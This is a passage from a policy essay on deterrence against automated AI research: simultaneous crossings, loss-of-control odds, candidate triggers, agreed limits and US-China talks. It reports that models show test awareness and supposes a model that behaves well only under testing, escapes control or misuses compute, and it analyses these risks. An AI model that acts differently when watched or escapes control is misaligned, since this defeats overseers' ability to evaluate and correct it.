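The 30-month gap appears when the follower gets nothing from the leader during the three months between their crossings. If both speed up together, perhaps because they use the same commercial tools, the gap stays at three months of progress at the old pace, which the follower can now cover in nine days. A theft can erase the gap, but it reopens if the thief is short of chips. Delaney raises this possibility about China, which might be unable to compete even if it had the same models as the United States.

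Projects that fall behind could keep up by copying the leader only if they copied fast enough. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* whether a country with a head start in AI could end up producing more than 99% of the world's output. He is fairly convinced by the objection that countries that had fallen behind might keep up by copying. A commenter under his post disagrees because leaks, spying and ordinary imitation happen at a human pace, which would not become 100 times faster just because the leader's progress did. A follower that takes three months to obtain and use each discovery is three months behind today. If the leader worked ten times faster, the same delay would put the follower behind by 30 months of progress at today's pace.

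Whitfill, in *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, doubts that self-improving AI would necessarily lock in the American lead over China. But if companies kept their best agents to themselves, commercial diffusion might bring every leading developer close to the threshold, then stop just as the first one crossed it.

A lead can keep growing after both developers have crossed if progress goes on accelerating. Suppose that capability *C* grows at a rate equal to its own square. Then

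*C* = 1/(*T* − *t*)

where *t* is the time in months and *T* is the month in which the formula runs off to infinity. (Real progress would hit some limit before that.) Let *T* be 10 for the leader and 13 for a follower on the same path three months behind. The leader is 1.3 times as capable in month 0, twice as capable in month 7 and four times as capable in month 9, though the follower is three months behind throughout. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, uses a simpler model in which capability grows at a rate proportional to itself. In that model, the ratio between two developers a fixed time apart never changes.

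Ten times the old pace is a strong assumption. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60% chance that AI improving its own software compresses more than three years of progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. At three times the old pace, a three-month lead would be worth nine months of progress at the old pace, though a leader might briefly go much faster than its average for the year.

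### Whether the gap would be decisive

A lead in AI still has to be turned into a lead in something that frightens a nuclear power, such as the ability to find its missile submarines. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and submarines that navies had expected to stay hidden for decades might be easy to find. But three months of research at the faster pace would yield only 30 months of progress, and the leader would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea.

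A lead may not last. If the leader's progress levels off, a follower three months behind reaches the same level three months later. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to do something irreversible in those three months, such as disarming the follower or crippling its AI projects.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with a lead in AI might then afford enough of it to make a disarming nuclear strike realistic. Delaney thinks such a strike would be hard even for an early superintelligence, since a rival can keep its nuclear command systems off any network, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would invite retaliation. Delaney's doubts seem stronger if the lead is only a few months, because factories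 and missile defences take years to build.

Even so, equally good AI systems would not guarantee equal power. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models rival blocs by their AI, how widely their economies use it and their computing infrastructure. It warns that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's can close the gap in AI without closing the other two. China could cross on the same day as the United States and still fall steadily behind because it had fewer data centres to run its AI.

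Small differences in AI may also have large effects. Pruet and colleagues point out that many military operations contain traps, where a move looks attractive until its consequences appear several steps later. A slight advantage in planning could decide the operation if it lets one side's AI detect a trap that the other's misses. A government would struggle to know beforehand whether a gap in AI capability was small enough to be safe.

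Countries without a leading developer would not have parity. According to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, self-improving AI could put the leading AI powers permanently out of reach of middle powers. Russia would then have to worry about self-improving AI in both the United States and China. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage rival projects because it can't otherwise compete. If so, a simultaneous crossing would leave Russia still afraid of rival projects, with several more of them to attack.

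### Loss of control without a leader

Some dangers depend on what an AI can do, regardless of who is ahead. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a speaker says that distillation keeps a follower behind the frontier. But even a follower that stays six to nine months behind will eventually have models capable enough to be a concern in themselves.

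Loss of control is one such danger. If an AI escaped in California, having an equally advanced AI would not obviously protect China.

Lermen gives two reasons to expect automated research to make this more likely, whoever does it. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, so they would have to trust other AIs to summarise the work. Lermen also expects automation to speed up capability research more than safety research, because agents can measure their success at capability research much more easily.

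More projects mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose that each of *n* projects has the same chance *p* of losing control of its AI, and that what happens at one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all of them stay in control is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, which is only an illustration, the chance of at least one failure is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six.

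Competition might also raise the risk at each project. A company two years ahead of everyone else could stop for six months to investigate a worrying result, but stopping would be much harder for one of six companies only weeks apart. If competition raised *p* to 10%, the chance of at least one failure among six would be 47%. The companies would also have little time to learn from each other's accidents, since all six would already be running recursions when the first accident happened.

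The commenter who defended MAIM counts stealing a model as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between states. But theft also adds a project, so it can make loss of control more likely even as it reduces the fear of domination. If China steals the only model capable of a recursion and runs it, two countries can lose control instead of one, and on the figures above the risk rises from 5% to almost 10%.

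### When projects share a flaw

The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for companies that build similar systems in similar ways. An AI safety textbook by the French centre CeSIA calls this similarity "homogeneity" and treats it as one of the main ways that possible AI futures differ. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models make some of the same research mistakes, which is some evidence of shared faults. Turning against developers would be a different kind of failure from a research mistake, but similar training could cause models to share either.

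Companies that use similar safety tests could all miss the same problem. Lermen reports that models can often tell when someone is testing them. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview during tests, it found signs of this awareness in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. A model that behaved well only during tests might pass the tests at all six companies.

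In the next table, each project's risk stays at 5%, but the portion that comes from a flaw shared by all six varies. When the shared flaw makes one project fail, all six fail.

| Source of each project's 5% risk | At least one of six fails | All six fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely its own | 26% | 1 in 64 million |
| Half its own, half shared | 17% | 2.5% |
| Entirely shared | 5% | 5% |

If the projects' AIs share the same flaws, it is less likely that any project fails but much more likely that they all fail at once. Whether this is worse than having independent flaws depends on whether the other projects could help contain an AI that escaped. If five companies still had AIs they could trust, they might use them to find the escaped one and repair the damage. If a single escape would be fatal, the other five couldn't help, and shared flaws would be better because they make it less likely that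 any AI escapes.

### Stopping one project out of six

A government might respond to the higher risk by threatening sabotage, but stopping one project would achieve little. If each of six projects has an independent 5% risk of failure, disabling one lowers the chance of at least one failure from 26% to 23%. The government would have to stop four to bring it below 10%. If the risk came entirely from a shared flaw, stopping five of the six would still leave it at 5%.

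A simultaneous crossing may therefore give governments less reason to fear domination and more reason to fear loss of control, but no single company would be to blame for the increased risk of losing control. If Beijing threatened one company, that company could reply that it was no more dangerous than the other five, two of which were Chinese.

Beijing could at least stop those two without risking a war. On the same figures, stopping them would cut the chance of a failure from 26% to 19%. But it would also leave China with no recursion of its own, so Beijing would again have to fear an American lead.

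## Which triggers would single out one project?

Beijing faces six offenders in that example partly because of how it worded its threat. A ban on automated AI research covers every company that has automated its research, while a ban on getting a year ahead of everyone else could cover only one. A deterrer that foresees a simultaneous crossing might therefore look for a different trigger. The table compares nine candidates, though its entries for late 2026 are rough because companies publish different figures and some publish very little.

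| Trigger | Who is over it in late 2026? | Would crossings cluster? | Does it pick out one project? | Could a foreign state see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of a lab's code | Anthropic, and probably the other leaders | Yes | No | Only if the lab publishes figures |
| A company reaches its own threshold for automated AI research | Nobody has announced it; Anthropic says it may be close | Probably | Only because companies define it differently | Mostly through the company's own statements |
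| A large fleet of AIs does research with no human involved | Probably nobody | Yes, among American leaders | Only briefly | Not without access to the lab's work |
| AI doubles a lab's rate of progress | Possibly Anthropic, but estimates vary widely; unknown elsewhere | Unclear | Perhaps, but not always the most advanced one | Hardly |
| A lab devotes a set amount of computing power to automated research | Depends on the amount | Less than for ability | Perhaps the best-equipped lab | The total, but not its use |
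| A project gets six months ahead of all others | Probably nobody | Impossible | Yes, if anyone qualifies | Roughly, from public models |
| A project hides, hardens its sites or refuses inspection | Most labs, to some degree | Yes for security, less for refusals | Yes, if the others accept inspection | Refusals and large building works, yes |
| A country makes advanced AI chips | The existing producers | They crossed long ago | A supplier, not a lab | Yes |
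| An owner concentrates a set amount of computing power | Depends on the amount | Yes, if builders expand together | Only if set above most existing sites | Yes |

The leading labs would tend to cross the triggers that are easiest to state together. Triggers that could single out one project depend on its size, its lead or what it conceals. These are harder for a deterrer to verify or easier for the project's owner to dispute.

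### Moving the line

A deterrer might hope that a more demanding threshold would leave only one project over it. Usually it wouldn't. Suppose the leader has *k* times as much as the follower of whatever the trigger measures, and that both amounts double every *d* months. The follower then crosses

*d* × log₂ *k*

months after the leader, wherever the line is. Raising the line makes both of them cross later but leaves the gap unchanged.

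For example, the length of task that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. If the leader's model can handle tasks one and a half times as long as the follower's, the two companies will cross the threshold about 2.3 months apart, whether it is set at week-long or year-long tasks. The gap would widen only if progress slowed as they approached it.

Fleet size can separate labs much more. In the earlier comparison, one lab could run 10,000 copies of a model and another only 200. If both double their capacity every six months, the smaller lab will take almost three years to reach the larger one's present size. A deterrer that wants to face one offender at a time should therefore measure something that differs greatly between labs or grows slowly. A test of ability would not separate the leading American companies for long, because their abilities are too similar.

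### Code and the companies' own thresholds

A trigger based on the share of code written by AI would already have failed. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, yet people still direct the company's research. If the threshold had been 50%, the deterrer would probably have had to threaten several companies before any of them had started a recursion.

The companies' own safety thresholds come closer to what MAIM's defenders fear. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the rate of progress, which Anthropic told investors in November it might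 soon reach.

The first test concerns what a model could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. This makes it a poor trigger if companies sell their models. If Anthropic sold a model that could replace its researchers, every lab that bought access would gain much the same ability on the same day. A lab that already had such a model also couldn't avoid an attack by leaving it unused, unless the deterrer accepted a promise not to use it. A trigger based on use would at least let the lab comply by keeping people in charge.

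OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says its highest level for AI self-improvement is reached by a superhuman AI research scientist, or by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Earlier versions of Google DeepMind's framework included a level for models that could do the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at about the same cost.

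If a deterrer used each company's own definition, it might threaten Anthropic for a twofold speedup while leaving OpenAI alone at a fourfold one. This would single out Anthropic only because it had chosen a lower threshold, and companies would soon learn to set theirs higher.

These thresholds also have a different purpose, which is to tell a company when to take more precautions. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches one of the levels for AI research needs a further review before Google releases it or uses it internally in high-risk ways. Google can keep developing the model without that review, and a rival government would probably care most about that development.

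A foreign state could sometimes learn of a crossing by reading the company's website. In August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed in September that the model had reached the critical level. Companies can be this open because the usual consequence of crossing is more safety work. If an announcement could lead to sabotage, they would have a strong reason to delay it or to decide that they hadn't crossed.

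They have plenty of room to decide that. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, it asked sixteen of its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic went back to the other five, found that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the final count as zero out of sixteen. It didn't question the eleven sceptics in the same way, though its conclusion may well have been right.

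Outsiders dispute later findings too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, objects to one of Anthropic's conclusions about autonomy under a heading that accuses the company of gaslighting its readers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, says that Google's framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". A foreign government would trust the companies' judgments even less than these reviewers do.

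### A measured speedup

Anthropic's second test shows that a speedup needs careful definition. An earlier version of the policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic later explained that this could mean either that AI's abilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. The company now specifies the first, because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

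The current policy gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. If a company's computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only place the figure between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on the analysis, so a foreign spy agency could hardly tell whether the speedup had reached 2.

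A speedup measured against a company's own past can also pick out the wrong company. Suppose one company's models used to gain 7 points a year on some index and now gain 14, while another's used to gain 14 and now gain 21. Only the first has doubled its rate, but the second is improving faster and may well be further ahead.

### Full autonomy as a narrower line

Hendrycks and Khoja give two replies to critics who say MAIM has no usable red line. The first is that MAIM already has one, since states can threaten an intelligence recursion without threatening research in which AI only assists people. Hendrycks and Khoja think disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI by themselves.

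The narrower line does keep states from having to threaten the whole industry now. Every leading lab uses AI in its research, but probably none has handed the research over to AI. METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic had a chance to edit the summary before publication, though METR approved the final text.

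But even if no project has crossed a threshold yet, they could still all cross it together. The formula above applies to a narrow threshold as much as to a broad one. Requiring a large fleet helps more than requiring full autonomy because it excludes labs without many chips, though it would do little to separate four well-equipped American companies.

A company could also easily avoid full autonomy on paper. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A company could satisfy this by paying one employee to approve every new training run without reading the plan. This would be nearly as dangerous as fully autonomous recursion, but the company could show an inspector that a human had approved each run.

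Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Krystal Jackson asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) how to tell routine AI development apart from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Asking about configurations seems more promising than asking about a model's ability, because two labs can use the same model very differently. Agents at one lab might tune the code while people decide what to train, while agents at the other might choose the training data, judge the results and start the next run. A regulator could require stronger safeguards only at the second lab.

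A deterrer would have to find out which arrangement each lab had, and labs with different arrangements might look the same from outside. The Institute for Security and Technology's page for its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, "but no consensus on what that should look like". Even if regulators agreed on which configuration was dangerous, several labs could adopt it in the same quarter.

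### What researchers think of red lines

The interview study by Field and colleagues helps explain why a better definition is so hard to write. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should prompt a big response from developers or governments if crossed.

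Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were split over whether red lines for autonomous research were a good idea, and even the supporters saw problems. The sample was not random, one author coded the interviews, and the team used Claude to sort people's positions into categories. The study is therefore better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view.

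A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit remarked that the more concrete a red line is, the further it gets from the risk it stands for. Eight of the interviews mentioned coding ability as a milestone, and the share of code written by AI is easy to state, but it measures typing more than research judgment. A frontier-lab researcher worried that the world might reach a fixed threshold, such as automated AI research, and find that it was "not that big of a deal", as happened with AI-written code, on the evidence of 2026.

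Another frontier-lab researcher expected it to be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. A third researcher, who had left a frontier company, said that a line set too early could handicap beneficial work, while one set too late would be useless when people needed it. Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid thresholds.

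These researchers were discussing rules that a regulator might enforce. A regulator can fine six companies for the same offence and give all six a hearing, so it has less need than a deterrer does for a trigger that singles out one. It can also amend a rule that turns out badly, whereas a deterrer that mistakenly destroys a data centre can't undo the attack.

### Computing power and earlier lines

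Computing power is the most promising measure of scale, since the leaders have far more of it than most followers and nobody can build a large data centre quickly. A foreign state can see big sites by satellite and estimate their capacity from their power supply and cooling. But it can't see whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to run automated research, and a site could switch from one to the other within days.

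Companies may have good reason to make that switch. One researcher in the interview study suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. In ten interviews, people gave the shortage of computing as a reason to keep research models internal. A company that raised the share of its chips used for automated research from one-fifth to four-fifths would quadruple its computing for that research without adding a building. A rival's best clue might be that customers suddenly faced higher prices or tighter limits.

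Abecassis thinks a trigger at automated research would come too late, and suggests an earlier one that is easier to monitor. MIRI's critique proposes the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could then stop developers earlier, but this would also delay some of AI's other benefits.

Chip factories are few, large and slow to build, so a deterrer would have years to notice a new one. But the existing factories passed any such threshold long ago, and they supply many labs at once. Threatening the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, for example, would put pressure on most of the leading developers without singling one out. A threat against a new factory would have a clearer target, but the factory's owner might have no AI project.

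A threshold based on data centre size would catch developers more directly. If it were set at one gigawatt, several American companies could cross it at around the same time, because they have been building sites that large in parallel. A ten-gigawatt threshold would catch fewer of them at first. Companies could respond by spreading their chips over smaller sites, and a deterrer would then need to know which sites were part of the same project.

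Abecassis wanted a line that states could monitor, and didn't intend it to isolate one company. In its critique, MIRI calls for deterrence that "forestalls advanced AI development altogether", so all the leading developers would have to stop. The deterrer would again face the problem of threatening everyone at once, but it could see who had complied and would have more time to act before anybody built a superintelligence.

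### The size of the lead

Only one project can be six months ahead of all the others, so a trigger based on lead never has more than one target. It also fits the main fear behind MAIM better than a trigger based on recursion does. Hendrycks and Khoja repeatedly describe the danger as one state having *sole* access to superhuman AI scientists or to superintelligence.

The comparison has to include every other project, though. Suppose Beijing measures each American company only against the best Chinese one and finds leads of nine, eight, seven and five months. Three companies are then over a six-month line, so this method can single out the United States but not a particular company. Measured against all the other projects, the leader is only a month ahead and no company is over the line. Beijing would probably prefer the first method, since an American company's small lead over its American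 competitors would do little to reassure China.

A leading company also can't easily control the size of its lead. If the second-placed company pauses for two months, as a safety precaution or because of sabotage, the leader may exceed the limit without doing anything new. Its competitors keep their best models private, so the leader might not know where the limit is, and it can't comply without knowing that.

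The leader could get back under the limit by slowing down or by helping the others catch up. It might sell its best research model or neglect to protect it from theft. Spreading the model in either way would reduce the fear that one state will dominate the rest, but more projects could then start a recursion and lose control of it.

A company accused of a six-month lead could plausibly dispute it, because measured lags are uncertain by months and depend on the choice of test.

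### Secrecy, hardening and refusal

Hendrycks and Khoja come close to proposing a trigger based on conduct. They say that if a rival hardens its projects and ignores demands for transparency, even after milder sabotage, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Such a rule could single out one company among six equally advanced ones. If five let inspectors in and the sixth refused, the deterrer would know which one to threaten, and the sixth could end the threat by admitting inspectors.

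Secrecy alone would be a worse trigger. A government can't respond to a project it doesn't know about, and nearly every lab practices ordinary commercial secrecy, such as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, so secrecy wouldn't single out one project.

Companies also have good reasons to harden their systems. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra include stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers that reach the threshold for automated AI research be able to defend against the strongest attackers outside any credible safety agreement, including top-tier states. If several labs crossed the threshold together and followed this advice, they would all harden their systems together, and a rival might interpret this as preparation for war even though it was partly a precaution against theft.

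A deterrer could distinguish between kinds of hardening. Encrypting a model makes it harder to steal but does not protect the building from a missile. Moving the project into a mountain suggests that the owner expects an attack, and satellites might detect the digging. But defences against a cyberattack look much the same whether the owner fears thieves or saboteurs.

Refusal of inspection is easier to observe than secrecy or hardening, but it means little unless the terms offered were ones a reasonable company could accept. If China demanded access to American labs and offered none to its own, all four American companies would refuse, probably on Washington's orders. Both governments would have to find the terms acceptable, so the terms would need to be settled in negotiations over limits.

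### Ambiguity, talks and early escalation

Hendrycks and Khoja's second reply is that deterrence doesn't need a precise line announced in advance, because states can refine a rough one through talks or small early attacks. They describe deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk, which states can do through red lines, strategic ambiguity and continuing communication. They add that tax law, one of the few areas of law that relies on precise rules instead of terms like "reasonable", is particularly fragile.

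Ambiguity could help to separate the crossings. If nobody knows exactly where the line is, cautious companies may stop well short of it while a bold one continues alone, which would give the deterrer an obvious target. But if the bold company went unpunished for a few months, the cautious ones would conclude that it was safe to follow.

The comparison with "reasonable" conduct works less well when everyone has crossed the threshold. Courts often judge whether someone took reasonable care by looking at what others in the same trade do. If all six companies were running recursions, each could point to the other five. Courts can also hear many cases without the risk of war.

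Talks could single out a project more easily, because a government can discuss particular projects once it knows who has crossed the threshold. Beijing might tell Washington privately that it could tolerate three of the four American projects but not the largest. That would identify a target without a general rule, and both sides could revise it as the race changed. But talks would take time, and the leading American companies might cross within a few months of one another. The company that had to stop would also want to know why its competitors could continue.

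A small attack is likely to send a clear message only if it comes before other projects cross the threshold. If Beijing disrupts the first American recursion within two weeks, the other companies can see what provoked the attack. If it waits until four are running and disrupts one, they may think it chose that company for its size, its lead or its poor security. Early escalation is therefore most useful to a deterrer that can respond quickly, but such a deterrer is also the least likely to face a simultaneous crossing.

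### Combining triggers

A deterrer could try to avoid these weaknesses by requiring several conditions at once. It might threaten only a project that runs more than 5,000 AI researchers without human direction, is six months ahead of all others and refuses inspection. At most one project could qualify. But if the deterrer judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all three right only about half the time.

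Each extra condition also gives a developer another way to stay within the rules. A leader could keep its fleet and its lead by admitting inspectors or by running just under 5,000 AIs. Six equally advanced companies could all refuse inspection and still be safe from attack, because none would have the lead. The rule might prevent one project from secretly extending its lead, but it would permit all six recursions and the accompanying risk of losing control.

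## Could an agreed limit restore a target?

When a deterrer announces a trigger on its own, no other state has promised to respect it. If Washington and Beijing accepted the same limit and enforced it at home, a company that broke it would stand out. Suppose they agree that people must direct all AI research, and all six companies in the earlier example comply. If one American company then hands its research over to AI agents, Beijing can name the company, cite Washington's promise, and give Washington a deadline for stopping it. Because the Chinese companies are still complying, Washington can't reply that they are doing the same.

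The agreement would also make holding back more attractive. A company that expects its five competitors to comply loses less by complying. A demand to stop also sounds less like a demand to fall behind if the side making it has stopped too. And a deterrer that could manage only one attack would have only one offender to target, rather than many.

An agreed limit would not restore a target if several companies violated it together, and an agreement could make that easier. Companies are now months apart, but the others would catch up with the leader while it waited at the limit. If the agreement then collapsed, all six could cross within days.

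### What the two sides would have to settle

The two governments would first need a common measure that applies to every company. The companies' own thresholds differ too much to serve, since each government could accuse the other while believing its own companies innocent. The governments would also have to agree on the level of the limit. Freezing every company at its current level would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would have little reason to accept it. Washington might object to a ceiling that every company could reach, because it would let Chinese companies catch up.

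They would also need verification, and even good inspections can produce false accusations. Suppose an inspection catches a real violation 80% of the time and wrongly reports one 5% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that a given company is cheating, a reported violation raises that chance to 64%. If the agreement is working well and the initial chance is only 2%, the report raises it to 25%, so about three in four reports are false alarms. A second, independent inspection with the same result would raise it to 84%. An agreement should therefore leave time for a second inspection before anyone attacks.

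The hardest part may be deciding how to treat companies already over the limit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised as nuclear-weapon states those that had exploded a device before 1967. That date had passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so no government could rush a test to qualify. An AI agreement could also use a past cutoff date, but the start of a recursion is much harder to date than a bomb test. Companies now have reason to hide a crossing, but such a cutoff would give them reason to claim they had crossed before it.

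Exempting the early crossers would also leave the most advanced projects running, which rivals fear most. The alternative is to make everyone return below the threshold. A company could do that by putting people in charge of its research again, without closing a data centre, but it could reverse the change just as easily.

### How the proposals would treat several developers

Researchers at MIRI published the most sweeping proposal, a draft treaty, in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, track advanced chips, check how their owners use them, and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Every developer would have to stay under the same cap, regardless of who was ahead or who had crossed first. Any large unapproved training run would be a violation, and inspectors could look for one by accounting for chips rather than by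 judging how autonomous a lab's research was. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, allow for a recursion that several states supervise together and for off-switches that states control jointly. A single supervised project would relieve some of the competitive pressure that, in their view, pushes states to risk losing control. It would also simplify targeting, because every recursion outside the project would be a violation.

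Joint off-switches could instead let all six companies keep running, as long as the other side could shut each one down. A company that disconnected its switch would become the target. But the switch would let Beijing stop an American project at will, much as successful sabotage would. Washington would therefore accept it only if it had the same power over Chinese projects. Both governments would also have to be confident that no company had a second data centre without a switch.

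A milder option is the rule from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI should improve itself without human approval, though a company could satisfy it with a purely formal approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) agrees that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear and recommends other steps for developers. Its recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its contributors include researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab as well as Western organisations.

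They recommend that when agents automate most of a lab's research and engineering, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and should be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing. Once agents can dramatically speed up progress toward catastrophic abilities, developers should also quickly tell their home governments about new dangers, and secure their software against theft by well-resourced attackers or by the AIs themselves.

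Several labs may already have crossed the first of these thresholds. A lab reaches it when losing its agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If losing half the staff would halve output, a lab reaches the threshold when its agents double output. Anthropic's research staff estimated a fourfold gain in March, and the company would still be past the threshold if the true gain were just over twofold.

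That would be awkward for a deterrer, but Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They ask labs to have the safeguards in place by the time they reach the thresholds. If six labs had automated most of their research and only one couldn't explain how its latest model was trained, that lab would stand out even though all six had crossed. However, the warnings they recommend go only to home governments. Beijing would learn of an American violation only if Washington shared it or Chinese spies discovered it.

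In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter itself does not set a limit. The signatories may matter more than the text, because a company's employees would be among the first to know if it broke a promise.

### A wait between one model and the next

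In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies and governments in democracies coordinate on limits, and that they then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would make some of this compulsory.

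The commentator Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) summarises the outline, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases, and companies could not proceed with a model whose safety and security had not kept up with its abilities. Companies would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successor.

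Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Its effect depends on how fast the company is moving. If a model needs *b* days to help build its successor and the wait is *w* days, the company gets through

365/(*b* + *w*)

generations a year. The table gives some examples, with invented building times.

| Wait | 180 days to build | 30 days to build | 7 days to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 12 | 52 |
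| 14 days | 1.9 | 8.3 | 17 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 90 days | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait would reduce the number of generations a company completes by about a third at the slowest of these speeds and by more than nine-tenths at the fastest. The rule would therefore slow rapid recursion the most, without anyone having to define it. The real effect would be weaker than the table suggests, because the previous model could keep working during the wait. Companies might also avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last.

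If all six companies had to observe the 90-day wait, the target would be whichever company put a new model to work too early. Satellites couldn't detect that, but the evaluators inside the company might. Companies would be strongly tempted to skip the wait, because doing so once would gain them three months and, according to Parekh, Amodei says the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

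Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, during which new models can still do safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the shorter wait to pressure to keep pace with competitors. The company also delayed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. A company that dropped one would not be breaking an agreement, so nobody would have grounds to punish it.

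The plan would help with threats between states because it would give Washington legal power to stop a training run. Beijing could then demand that Washington stop a particular company, knowing that Washington had the power to do so. But Amodei rejects a pause, wants to keep export controls on China, and says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should help enforce a limit designed to keep them behind.

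### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI several times in 2026, but they have agreed mainly to keep talking. Trump and Xi signed nothing on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Their officials held a first AI dialogue in September, which *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. At the White House that month, Xi urged that AI stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs (*'Under human control'*, The Business Times, 2026).

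Xinhua's list of results from the September visit, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a regular AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

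An incident channel could help a deterrer even without an agreed limit. If Beijing suspected that an American company had started a recursion, it could ask Washington before attacking. Washington might lie, but it might also show that the suspected data centre was serving customers.

The US and Chinese governments do not yet seem to use the same terms. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's list calls them the "AI Dialogue". When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI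 at Third Summit* (2026).

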